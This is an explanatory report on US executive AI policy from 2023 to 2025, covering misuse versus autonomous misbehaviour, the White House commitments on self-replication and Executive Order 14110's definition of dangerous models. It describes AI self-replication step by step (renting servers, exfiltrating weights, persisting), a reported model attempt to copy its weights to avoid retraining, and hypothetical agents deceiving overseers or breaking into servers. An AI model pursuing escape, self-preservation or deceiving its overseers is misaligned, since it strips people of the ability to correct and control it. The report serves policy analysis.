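# Misuse and autonomous misbehaviour in US executive AI policy, 2023 to 2025

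## What counts as misuse, what counts as autonomous misbehaviour, and what can a president order?

US executive AI policy consists of the orders, memoranda, rules and plans that the president and federal agencies, rather than Congress, use to deal with artificial intelligence. It grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Biden administration and then the second Trump administration published most of the documents that shaped it between July 2023 and July 2025. Officials in both described the gravest dangers of advanced AI mainly as things people might do with it, above all building weapons and hacking. The documents also cover the worry that an AI system might do harm nobody told it to do, but the obligations they impose to address it vary widely. Following this second worry through the documents requires distinguishing harms by who or what causes them, and documents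 by how much force they have.

### Who causes the harm

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent breaks into a company's computer network, the damage may look the same whatever the cause, but the break-in can happen in at least three ways.

Suppose first that a criminal tells the agent to find a way in and bring back customer records, and the agent complies. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person does by deliberately using an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, and in misuse that party is the user. It therefore recommends that developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit its riskier abilities to vetted users, watch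 for suspicious use, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

Now suppose that a firm uses the agent to test its own defences, which is ordinary practice in computer security. The list of network addresses is out of date, and the agent breaks into another company that now owns one of them. This is an accident, because nobody intended it and nothing available to the agent showed that the address had changed hands. Shah and colleagues call such cases "mistakes" and give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to deal with most mistakes, and they think mistakes are much less likely to lead to severe harm than the other causes are.

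In the third version, an employee asks the agent for a report on market prices and tells it to use only public sources. The best figures are on a competitor's private server. The agent finds a weak password, uses it to get in and takes the figures. This is autonomous misbehaviour, which means harmful conduct by an AI system that no user or operator asked for or intended.

Accidents are also unintended, so the second and third cases need to be distinguished carefully. The agent with the bad address list was doing its assigned task on wrong facts, and a corrected list would have prevented the harm. The agent with the price report had the right facts and crossed a limit anyway. A more skilful agent would probably have caught the stale address, but more skill would only have made the raid on the competitor go more smoothly. Shah and colleagues therefore list better capabilities among the remedies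 for mistakes. For unintended goals, by contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned, cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them.

The usual explanation for the third case is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they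 moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. Neither example involves malice. Shah and colleagues do define misalignment as harm that a system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent, but they use the word broadly enough to include a bias that a model has merely absorbed in training.

Autonomous misbehaviour is an event, such as a break-in that nobody asked a model to carry out, and misalignment is a cause of such events. Officials can so require a company to report the break-in without first settling why the model did it.

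Some real cases will be harder to classify. An attacker can plant hidden instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them against its user's wishes (security researchers call this prompt injection). This is misuse by an outsider, because a person planned it, but it would look like autonomous misbehaviour to the employee who asked for the price report. Shah and colleagues describe a mixed case, in which a misaligned system gets a criminal's help to smuggle out its own weights. They group risks to help choose remedies, and acknowledge that the groups overlap.

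Protecting against one of these dangers may not protect against the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI agents with broad abilities, could cause catastrophe through either. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to misbehave on its own but more useful to a criminal. They hold that alignment methods could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but that many current ones plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Because they were writing about systems that did not yet exist, their argument suggests the direction of the tradeoff but does not measure its size.

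Loss of control goes beyond misbehaviour and means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. If the employee notices the raid on the competitor and shuts the agent down, the agent has misbehaved but people have not lost control of it. If the agent has already copied itself to servers that its operator cannot reach, and every attempt to remove it fails, they have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the January 2025 edition of the same survey, uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and classes such scenarios as hypothetical. Experts disagree widely on how likely they are. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

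According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need three things to cause harm by undermining human control: the ability to do so, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. For instance, an agent with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

A model's capability is what it can do when pushed, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. To measure hacking capability, a tester sets up a practice network and tells the agent to break in. To measure propensity, the tester assigns an unrelated task, leaves a weakly protected server within reach without mentioning it, and watches whether the agent breaks in. A clear failure on the capability test is reassuring about all three versions of the break-in, because an agent that cannot get into a network will not do so on orders,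 by error or on its own. Success shows that a criminal could find the agent useful, but not whether the agent would ever break in without being asked.

### What force a document has

Whether anyone is obliged to act on a concern about AI depends a good deal on the kind of document it appears in. Six kinds recur between 2023 and 2025.

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president, addressed mainly to the officials who work under him. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that its legal force can come either from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from powers that Congress has given him by statute. Courts can strike down an order that neither source authorises. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down Bill Clinton's order barring government contracts with firms that permanently replaced lawful strikers.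 An order can therefore impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to do so.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the central document of the period, mostly directs federal agencies, and its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. To make companies report on their most powerful models, which the order calls "dual-use foundation models", Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

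An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. A successor can do that with a signature, for any reason, without asking Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress can also cancel an order that rests on powers it delegated, or refuse to fund it, though a president who supports the order can veto such legislation.

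Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything agencies did under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on federal rulemaking, he also instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them.

A national security memorandum is a presidential instruction to the departments that deal with defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Its title varies by administration (Trump's are "national security presidential memoranda"), and parts of the text may be secret. It binds officials as firmly as an executive order does. In the Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss advised the White House that a presidential directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its form, and that a directive, like an order, survives a change of administration until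 a later president acts. Moss did not discuss national security memoranda by name, but his reasoning covers them. A new president who revokes an executive order may therefore leave a memorandum on the same subject in force unless he acts on that too.

An agency rule is the instrument that reaches companies most directly, but it is slower to write than an order and harder to undo. An agency with authority from Congress normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then issues a final version. The final version has the force of law for the businesses it covers, but nobody is bound until it takes effect. A final rule lasts indefinitely, and a new administration that wants to repeal it usually has to go through the same steps again and may then have to defend the repeal in court.

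Agency guidance is advice, such as a manual on how to test a model before release. Companies have no legal duty to follow it unless a contract or a later rule requires them to. The agency can revise or withdraw guidance at any time, often without asking for public comment, so a new president can change it just by appointing someone who will revise or withdraw it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies, made in the cases here at the White House's request. It covers only the companies that sign, and it lasts as long as they choose to honour it or until a date they set. The next president has nothing to revoke and can stop asking for such promises. A president can also use a binding order to set up a voluntary scheme. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 requires agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government 30 days to examine certain new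 models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Finally, an action plan is a published list of what an administration means to do. It can direct every agency's attention, and an ambitious one may lead to orders, rules and spending. By itself it places no legal duty on companies, and agencies carry it out with the powers and money they already have. It lasts as long as the administration cares about it, and the next president can ignore it without having to revoke it.

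### The offices involved

The White House, meaning the president's own staff and councils, negotiates with companies and drafts the orders, memoranda and plans. Two parts of the Commerce Department matter most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance and houses the government's AI testing centre, which was first named the AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, ran the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110. The Energy Department looks after the nuclear arsenal and the national laboratories, and Biden told it to build tools to evaluate whether AI models produce outputs that could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect critical infrastructure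 such as power and water systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks.

### The main documents, July 2023 to July 2025

- July 2023: voluntary commitments by seven AI companies to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration, from the first international AI safety summit, in Britain.
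- May 2024: Seoul Declaration, from the second summit.
- July 2024: NIST's profile of the risks of generative AI, a guidance document.
- September 2024: BIS's proposed rule on reporting by AI developers.
- October 2024: Biden's national security memorandum on AI.
- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148, revoking Executive Order 14110.
- January 2025: Executive Order 14179, Trump's call for an AI action plan.
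- February 2025: statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: *America's AI Action Plan*.

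## What did companies promise the White House in 2023 about self-replicating models?

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first concerned red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm in order to find its flaws. The companies promised a detailed programme of red-teaming for every major public release of a new model within the commitments' scope, drawing on outside experts as well as their own staff. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, they would give "significant attention" to five subjects, in this order:

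1. biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways a system could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon;
2. hacking capabilities, with a reminder that the same capabilities can help defenders;
3. the effects of a system's interactions and its use of tools, including any capacity to control physical systems;
4. "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'";
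5. societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The weapons and hacking items describe help that a system might give to a person. The fourth item describes a model copying itself and mentions no user, which is the closest the commitments come to naming autonomous misbehaviour. But the item covers only the "capacity" to self-replicate. The companies promised to examine whether their models could do this, which a criminal might also order a model to do, but not whether a model would do it unasked.

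Two other commitments could apply after a model had copied itself without instructions. The companies agreed to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses such as "unsafe behaviors". Such copying would seem to fit both phrases, but the White House did not give it as an example.

### What the White House told the public

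Most people probably learned of the commitments from the fact sheet that the White House issued with them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprinted it with comments from its researchers as *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the fact sheet, the White House said that testing before release would guard against some of the most significant sources of AI risk, "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity", and against broader societal effects. It did not mention self-replication or tool use. The opening paragraphs of the full text mention the same three subjects as the fact sheet, so readers had to reach the details of the first commitment to find self-replication and tool use.

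The fact sheet's omission of self-replication does not prove that officials thought it unimportant, since a fact sheet has to be short and "such as" marks the items as examples. But the omission does seem to have shaped how people read the promise. Six CNAS researchers annotated the fact sheet, some at length, on chemical weapons, hacking, Chinese espionage, watermarks and the open release of models, but none mentioned self-replication. A law firm's note to clients, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), explained red-teaming as simulating "potential security attacks or misuse", which hardly covers a model acting on its own. The full list was publicly available, since OpenAI republished the whole text on its website.

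On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again highlighted biosecurity, cybersecurity and societal effects. These companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which kept the five subjects in the same order and the self-replication item word for word, but added that the subjects deserved attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

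That qualification is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is not going to replicate itself. It is less suitable for a general-purpose model, because the September text left each company to decide before testing whether self-replication was relevant to the model's capabilities, which is what the test is meant to find out.

### Which models, for how long, and who would check

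The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments therefore excluded GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, and anything no better than it, as Tim Fist pointed out in the CNAS commentary. It was also unclear what "current" meant for later models. If it meant July 2023, each company's flagship models would be covered once they had passed GPT-4. If it meant the frontier at the time of release, a company in second place could release a strong new model without the commitments requiring it to be tested.

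In September, the White House replaced this threshold with one that covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The new wording was a better fit for the new signatories, because several were well behind GPT-4 and might never have had to test a model under the July wording.

Both versions tied red-teaming to public releases, and neither required a company to finish testing a model before using it internally. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, for instance to write code on their own computers, and a model able to copy itself might have its best chance to do so there, where its weights are close by.

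The promise had no end date. The companies intended it to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House did not specify what would count. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not undo the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

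Wang and colleagues call it a key design flaw that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies' public promises or to tell the public about progress. Fist had asked for something similar in July 2023, when he wanted companies to have ways to prove that they had done enough.

The commitment contains no definition of self-replication, no required test and no result that would oblige a company to withhold a model, so even an inspector would have had little to check. A company could run one short test, find that its model copies itself easily, and release it the next day without breaking this commitment. The companies had separately promised to publish their safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, but only as far as they could do so responsibly.

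### Where the item came from and where it went

The promise about self-replication most likely originated with ARC Evals, a small group of testers in California. The group began inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now operates independently as METR. It tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, and METR dates its first public account of that work to 17 March 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, the same week. In it, OpenAI reported that ARC's preliminary experiments had found the early versions it examined ineffective at replicating on their own.

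ARC Evals had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic four months before both companies signed a promise that covered self-replication. The White House cited no source for that item, so the connection to ARC Evals is inferred from the timing and from who signed.

The self-replication item then moved into international documents. In July 2023 the White House said it would work with allies on a code of conduct for AI, and in September it described the company commitments as a complement to the Hiroshima Process, the Japanese-led talks on AI in the G7 group of large democracies. The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Its list of risks closely follows the White House's, with the self-replication item widened to include models that train other models. The code was also voluntary, and companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House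 text, so it did not bind them more firmly. Also on 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose reporting duty covered self-replication. Governments and companies took up autonomous replication again at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### What a replication test measures

An engineer with the right permissions can copy a model's weights with a single command. An agent trying to set up a working copy of itself outside its operator's control must also handle the steps before and after the copying, so testers usually divide the task into stages.

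The agent first needs a computer that can run the copy. A large model needs expensive specialised chips, which usually means renting them from a cloud company. In an easy test, the agent receives a funded account and instructions to rent a server. In a harder one, it starts with nothing and must earn or steal the money, or get through the identity checks that cloud companies and banks apply to new customers.

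The agent then has to get a copy of its own weights. Testers can build a mock company network, put a dummy file in it, and see whether the agent can find the file and send it out past access rules and traffic monitors. This stage is a real obstacle only for models whose developers keep the weights private. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in the same week as the July commitments, so an agent running on Llama 2 could have downloaded another copy.

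The agent must also get the copy running. It has to install the right software on the new machine, load the weights, and connect the copy to tools and standing instructions, so that the copy acts as an agent instead of waiting for someone to type a question.

The last stage is persistence, which means continuing to run even though servers crash, bills come due, and cloud companies close accounts when they notice something odd. A test might require the agent to set up copies that restart after a failure or move elsewhere before a shutdown. This stage is the most directly relevant to loss of control.

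An agent can score well on each stage separately and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time at each of the four stages, and that its result at one stage doesn't affect the next. Without retries, its chance of passing all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. Real agents can retry after some failures, which raises that chance, but if an agent can never pass one of the stages, its chance of completing the sequence is zero.

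### How well models have done

ARC Evals published the first detailed results in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which covers "autonomous replication and adaptation", an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. The researchers built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks. The easy tasks included finding a password in a set of files, and the hard ones included running a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the others.

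These results were reassuring only about the models of 2023. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out replication by agents in the near future, and that further training of the existing models might produce much more competent agents. ARC Evals presented the work as a pilot for the evaluations that larger models would need.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since built a much larger set of tests, RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks are in 20 groups, which follow the stages described above: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, running the copy and persisting. UK AISI tried five models. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent cloud servers and take weights out of weakly protected systems, but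 they had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. UK AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In December 2025, UK AISI published a summary of two years of government testing. Its main figure, quoted in the news outlet Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is that success on the self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

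That figure comes from tests that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as "simplified self-replication". Transformer quotes the institute's view that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to get and keep access to new computing resources. RepliBench had found much the same weaknesses in the spring. UK AISI also reported that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

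The rise in replication scores from 5% to 60% is still hard to dismiss. UK AISI reports that over roughly the same period, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%, so the improvement in replication looks like part of a general improvement at finishing long computer tasks. If so, replication scores will probably keep rising as companies build better coding agents, even if no one trains a model to replicate. The December 2025 figures also predate every model released in 2026.

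### Did the companies keep the promise?

Wang and colleagues made the fullest attempt to assess whether the companies kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

One of the 30 indicators was whether a company's red-teaming covered all five subjects on the White House list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for it. A company that tested for self-replication but neglected another subject scored zero, so the scores do not show that the other 14 companies ignored self-replication. Google, for example, lost the point because its technical report on its Gemini models left out system interaction and tool use. The researchers found no evidence that Amazon had tested for self-replication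 at all, though it may have run tests without disclosing them. They acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof.

The evidence the researchers cite for crediting Anthropic is also questionable, because it covers red-teaming on national security, CBRN weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication. Better evidence appears under a different indicator, where they record that Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 gave results for autonomous replication and adaptation. So Anthropic did test for self-replication, but the researchers did not cite this testing under the indicator meant to establish it.

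Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments, about 76%, before discussing the rest with their colleagues. Wang and colleagues name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreement. In an earlier check, which had less evidence to draw on, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies on the first anniversary how they had carried out the commitments, and six replied. It found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

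The companies scored worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, which they made with thieves and disloyal employees in mind. The same protections would also hinder a model trying to copy its own weights out. Wang and colleagues gave at least ten of the 16 companies no credit for this commitment. Some of the low scores may reflect sensible secrecy, because describing defences in detail helps attackers. Nevertheless, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed enough to earn two-thirds of the points.

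By 2025 some developers were testing for more than they had promised. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported on the model's propensity to replicate itself as well as its capability. In a few fictional scenarios the model tried to copy its weights to an outside server without permission, generally when it was led to believe that its developers were about to retrain it for plainly harmful purposes. Anthropic described this as rare and hard to bring about, and thought its security would stop a real attempt. The finding does not contradict UK AISI's remark about spontaneous attempts, since the testers had built the scenarios to provoke one. It does show that a model can try to copy itself under pressure, which a test of capability alone would have missed. METR, which examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, still considered replication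 as a possible route to catastrophe, but judged that route unlikely with this model.

The companies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their own safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would lead a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Its February 2025 revision dropped that threshold and kept one for automating AI research. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it replaced its replication threshold with one for AI research and a lower-level checkpoint for autonomous work.

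OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it moved autonomous replication from the categories it formally tracks to a list of subjects for further research. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. There is a case for giving replication lower priority, because a model that can speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, while a copy that cannot pay for its own servers is not much of a threat. But the research list has no thresholds, so under OpenAI's 2025 framework a high score on a replication test would not by itself require the company to delay a release. The 2023 commitment does not require a delay either.

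## How did Executive Order 14110 define a dangerous model, and why did weapons and hacking lead the list?

The companies' July 2023 commitments identified powerful models by comparing them with GPT-4 and its rivals. That was adequate for voluntary commitments, but Executive Order 14110 legally required developers of powerful models to report to the government, so it needed a definition that did not depend on which company's product led the market. Section 3(k) of the order provided one, under the term "dual-use foundation model".

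The order's term, "dual-use foundation model", suggests a concern with misuse. Governments have long applied "dual-use" to goods with both civilian and military purposes, such as certain chemicals and machine tools, and a machine tool does harm only when someone uses it to make weapon parts. But one of the dangerous abilities the definition gives as examples, evading human control, may not require a user who intends harm.

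### The conditions a model had to meet

To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model has to meet several conditions at once. Its developers must have trained it on "broad data", for instance text from across the internet. A model trained only on the structures of molecules therefore falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, had left such narrow models out of their own definition on purpose, because they thought targeted rules would suit them better. (The order's reporting duty did reach some biological models separately.)

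The model also "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, such as the next word of a sentence, so people do not have to label millions of examples by hand. The word "generally" allows exceptions. The model must also be useful "across a wide range of contexts". This requirement adds little, since broad training data tends to produce broad usefulness.

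The definition also requires a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts. The Biden administration gave no exact figure. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, is clearly big enough. The 13-billion-parameter version is debatable, and the smallest, with 7 billion, is clearly too small. Researchers don't usually set a minimum size for a "foundation model". Size is also a poor measure of danger, because a developer with better data or a better training method can get the same abilities from a smaller model. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point about computing power.

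These conditions describe an ordinary large language model. A model is "dual-use" if it also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained the reference to modification in *Noteworthy* (2023), CNAS's annotated copy of the order. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training can often change it, and can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model still meets the definition even if the company sells it with safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities.

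The risk must be to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or some combination of them. This phrase comes from the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which the order cites two entries earlier. Congress wrote it with the loss of power grids and water systems in mind, and it requires a threat to the country, not just to a single customer. It does not specify a cause, so it covers a model that does such damage unprompted as well as one following a terrorist's instructions.

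Nobody could apply this definition mechanically, because the drafters did not specify how good "high levels of performance" had to be, who would judge it, or how much effort an easy modification could take. Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that their similar definition was too imprecise for regulation. The order avoided this problem by tying the reporting duty, for the time being, to the amount of computing used in training. Trump's order of June 2026 instead leaves the NSA to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

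### Who does the evading?

Section 3(k) illustrates serious risk with three examples, introduced by "such as by", so they do not exhaust the category:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful hacking operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

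The order therefore mentioned AI systems that escape supervision. But the drafters did not specify who evades whom in the last example, so it could describe either autonomous misbehaviour or another form of misuse.

If a bank lets an AI agent trade on its behalf while risk officers watch, either the agent or a human trader using it could evade their oversight. The agent may learn that it earns more when the officers do not intervene, and start splitting its trades so that they look harmless. Or a dishonest trader may ask the agent to disguise his own losses, and the agent may do it well. To check for the trader's kind of evasion, a tester need only ask the model to falsify some records and see how convincing they are. Checking whether the agent would deceive its overseers requires putting the model itself under supervision and finding out whether it can get something past the monitor.

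The wording gives some support to the view that the drafters had in mind a user like the dishonest trader. The weapons and hacking examples both describe help that a model gives to people. "Permitting" fits that pattern, since a model that escaped its own supervision would be evading control, not just permitting evasion. The definition also refers to "tasks", which people usually set. In the closing sentence about safeguards, the drafters assume that the danger lies in users "taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". Training a model to refuse requests is a sensible precaution against a dishonest trader, but it does much less about an agent that deceives without being asked.

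But the closing sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. It is meant to stop companies from citing their safeguards as a reason not to report, and it does so for all three examples, whether a person or the model evades supervision. A user could also exploit a model's ability to escape supervision by ordering it to escape.

The word "human", however, suggests that the drafters had in mind control over AI systems rather than over people. If they had been thinking of traders and risk officers, "oversight" or "regulatory oversight" would have been enough, because everyone involved is human.

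The strongest evidence comes from outside the order. In July 2023, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues listed four dangerous capabilities that future models might have: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, hacking, and "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Without disinformation, the list matches the order's three examples in the same sequence, and the last entry is worded almost identically. The phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation" is unusual enough that two groups are unlikely to have arrived at it separately. A footnote in the white paper makes plain that the entry is about models deceiving people, since it describes a worry that future AI systems might develop "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users", which would make them very hard to control.

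None of the sources here confirms that the drafters copied the list, and both texts may have drawn on an earlier one. If the drafters did copy it, they chose to change "evading human control" to "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", since the original phrase would have fitted the grammar of section 3(k). They may have wanted a closer match with "enabling" in the hacking example, or to cover the dishonest trader as well as a model that evades control itself. The new wording covers both cases.

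At least one part of the government read the clause as describing a model that evades human control. Section 4.6 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, to study models whose weights anyone can download. In a note to the definition in NTIA's *Glossary*, the agency explains that the clause refers to "the as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control", and adds self-replication as another way they might do so. The agency also linked this risk to misuse, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and give it more permissions than its developer intended. A careless or malicious user could therefore create the conditions in which the model escapes control. Scharre, annotating the same clause for CNAS, did not specify who does the evading.

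The word "human", the white paper and NTIA's note make it likely that the drafters had the model in mind, perhaps along with its users. Elsewhere in the order, they also treated misuse as only one source of risk, since their definition of red-teaming lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" separately from the risks of misuse.

The deception clause in Section 3(k) covers only a model's ability to deceive, whereas Anderljung and colleagues were also concerned about its propensity to use that ability. The definition would include a model that could fool its overseers but never tried to, and exclude one that tried constantly but always got caught, unless some other ability qualified it. That is defensible in a rule meant to give early warning, since a clumsy deceiver does little damage. But officials could not have learned from the definition alone which models were inclined to misbehave.

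### Which agencies got which danger

Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, assigned most of the work that followed from the definition of a dangerous model.

| Danger | Who had to act | Task | Deadline from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, infrastructure and energy security | Energy Department (4.1(b)) | Build tools to test whether a model's outputs could pose such threats | 270 days |
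| Hacking and biology, as examples | NIST (4.1(a)) | Start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for judging harmful capabilities | 270 days |
| Failures of and attacks on critical infrastructure | Agencies responsible for each sector (4.3(a)) | Assess how the use of AI makes the sector more vulnerable | 90 days, then yearly |
| Hacking of banks | Treasury (4.3(a)) | Publish best practices on AI-specific security risks | 150 days |
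| Hacking of government systems | Defense and Homeland Security (4.3(b)) | Try out AI tools that find and fix software flaws | 180 days |
| CBRN weapons | Homeland Security (4.4(a)) | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make them, and advise the president on regulation | 180 days |
| Biological weapons | Defense (4.4(a)) | Commission a National Academies study | 120 days |
| Misuse of synthetic DNA | White House science office (4.4(b)) | Set up a framework for screening orders | 180 days |
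| Evasion of human control | Nobody | None | None |

Section 4.4 is the only part of section 4 devoted to a single family of weapons, and it opens by stating its purpose as reducing the risk of AI "being misused". Someone who wants to build a virus from a computer design needs synthetic DNA, which commercial suppliers make to order. Screening those orders could block an attack even if every safeguard on the AI model failed. Once the screening framework existed, agencies that fund life-science research had 180 days to require their researchers to buy only from suppliers that follow it. Homeland Security would then test whether the screening worked and report every year.

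CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the order names biological weapons in its passages on evaluating capabilities, company reports and reviewing government data. It takes this as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern. The instructions on government data mention autonomy only in the phrase "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". Officials were to consider whether publishing a dataset might help somebody build AI that hacks by itself. The order then told agencies to address CBRN risks when reviewing their own data, but did not mention hacking there.

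Hacking received a different kind of attention, because much of section 4.3 is about defence. The trials by Defense and Homeland Security put a model's skill at finding software flaws to use. The sector assessments extend beyond misuse to cover "critical failures" as well as attacks, so they would include an AI system that crashed part of the power grid through a fault. They concern AI that operators have installed, and do not address a system that conceals what it is doing.

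The order left officials room to work on the evasion of control. NIST had to write red-teaming guidelines for dual-use foundation models and could have included tests for deception. The Energy Department could also go beyond the threats on its list, which was a minimum. Companies had to report any test results on self-replication, and no other duty in the order came closer to covering a model acting on its own. But agencies had to produce work on biology because instructions with deadlines named it, and no instruction required work on deception.

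### Why biology and hacking came first

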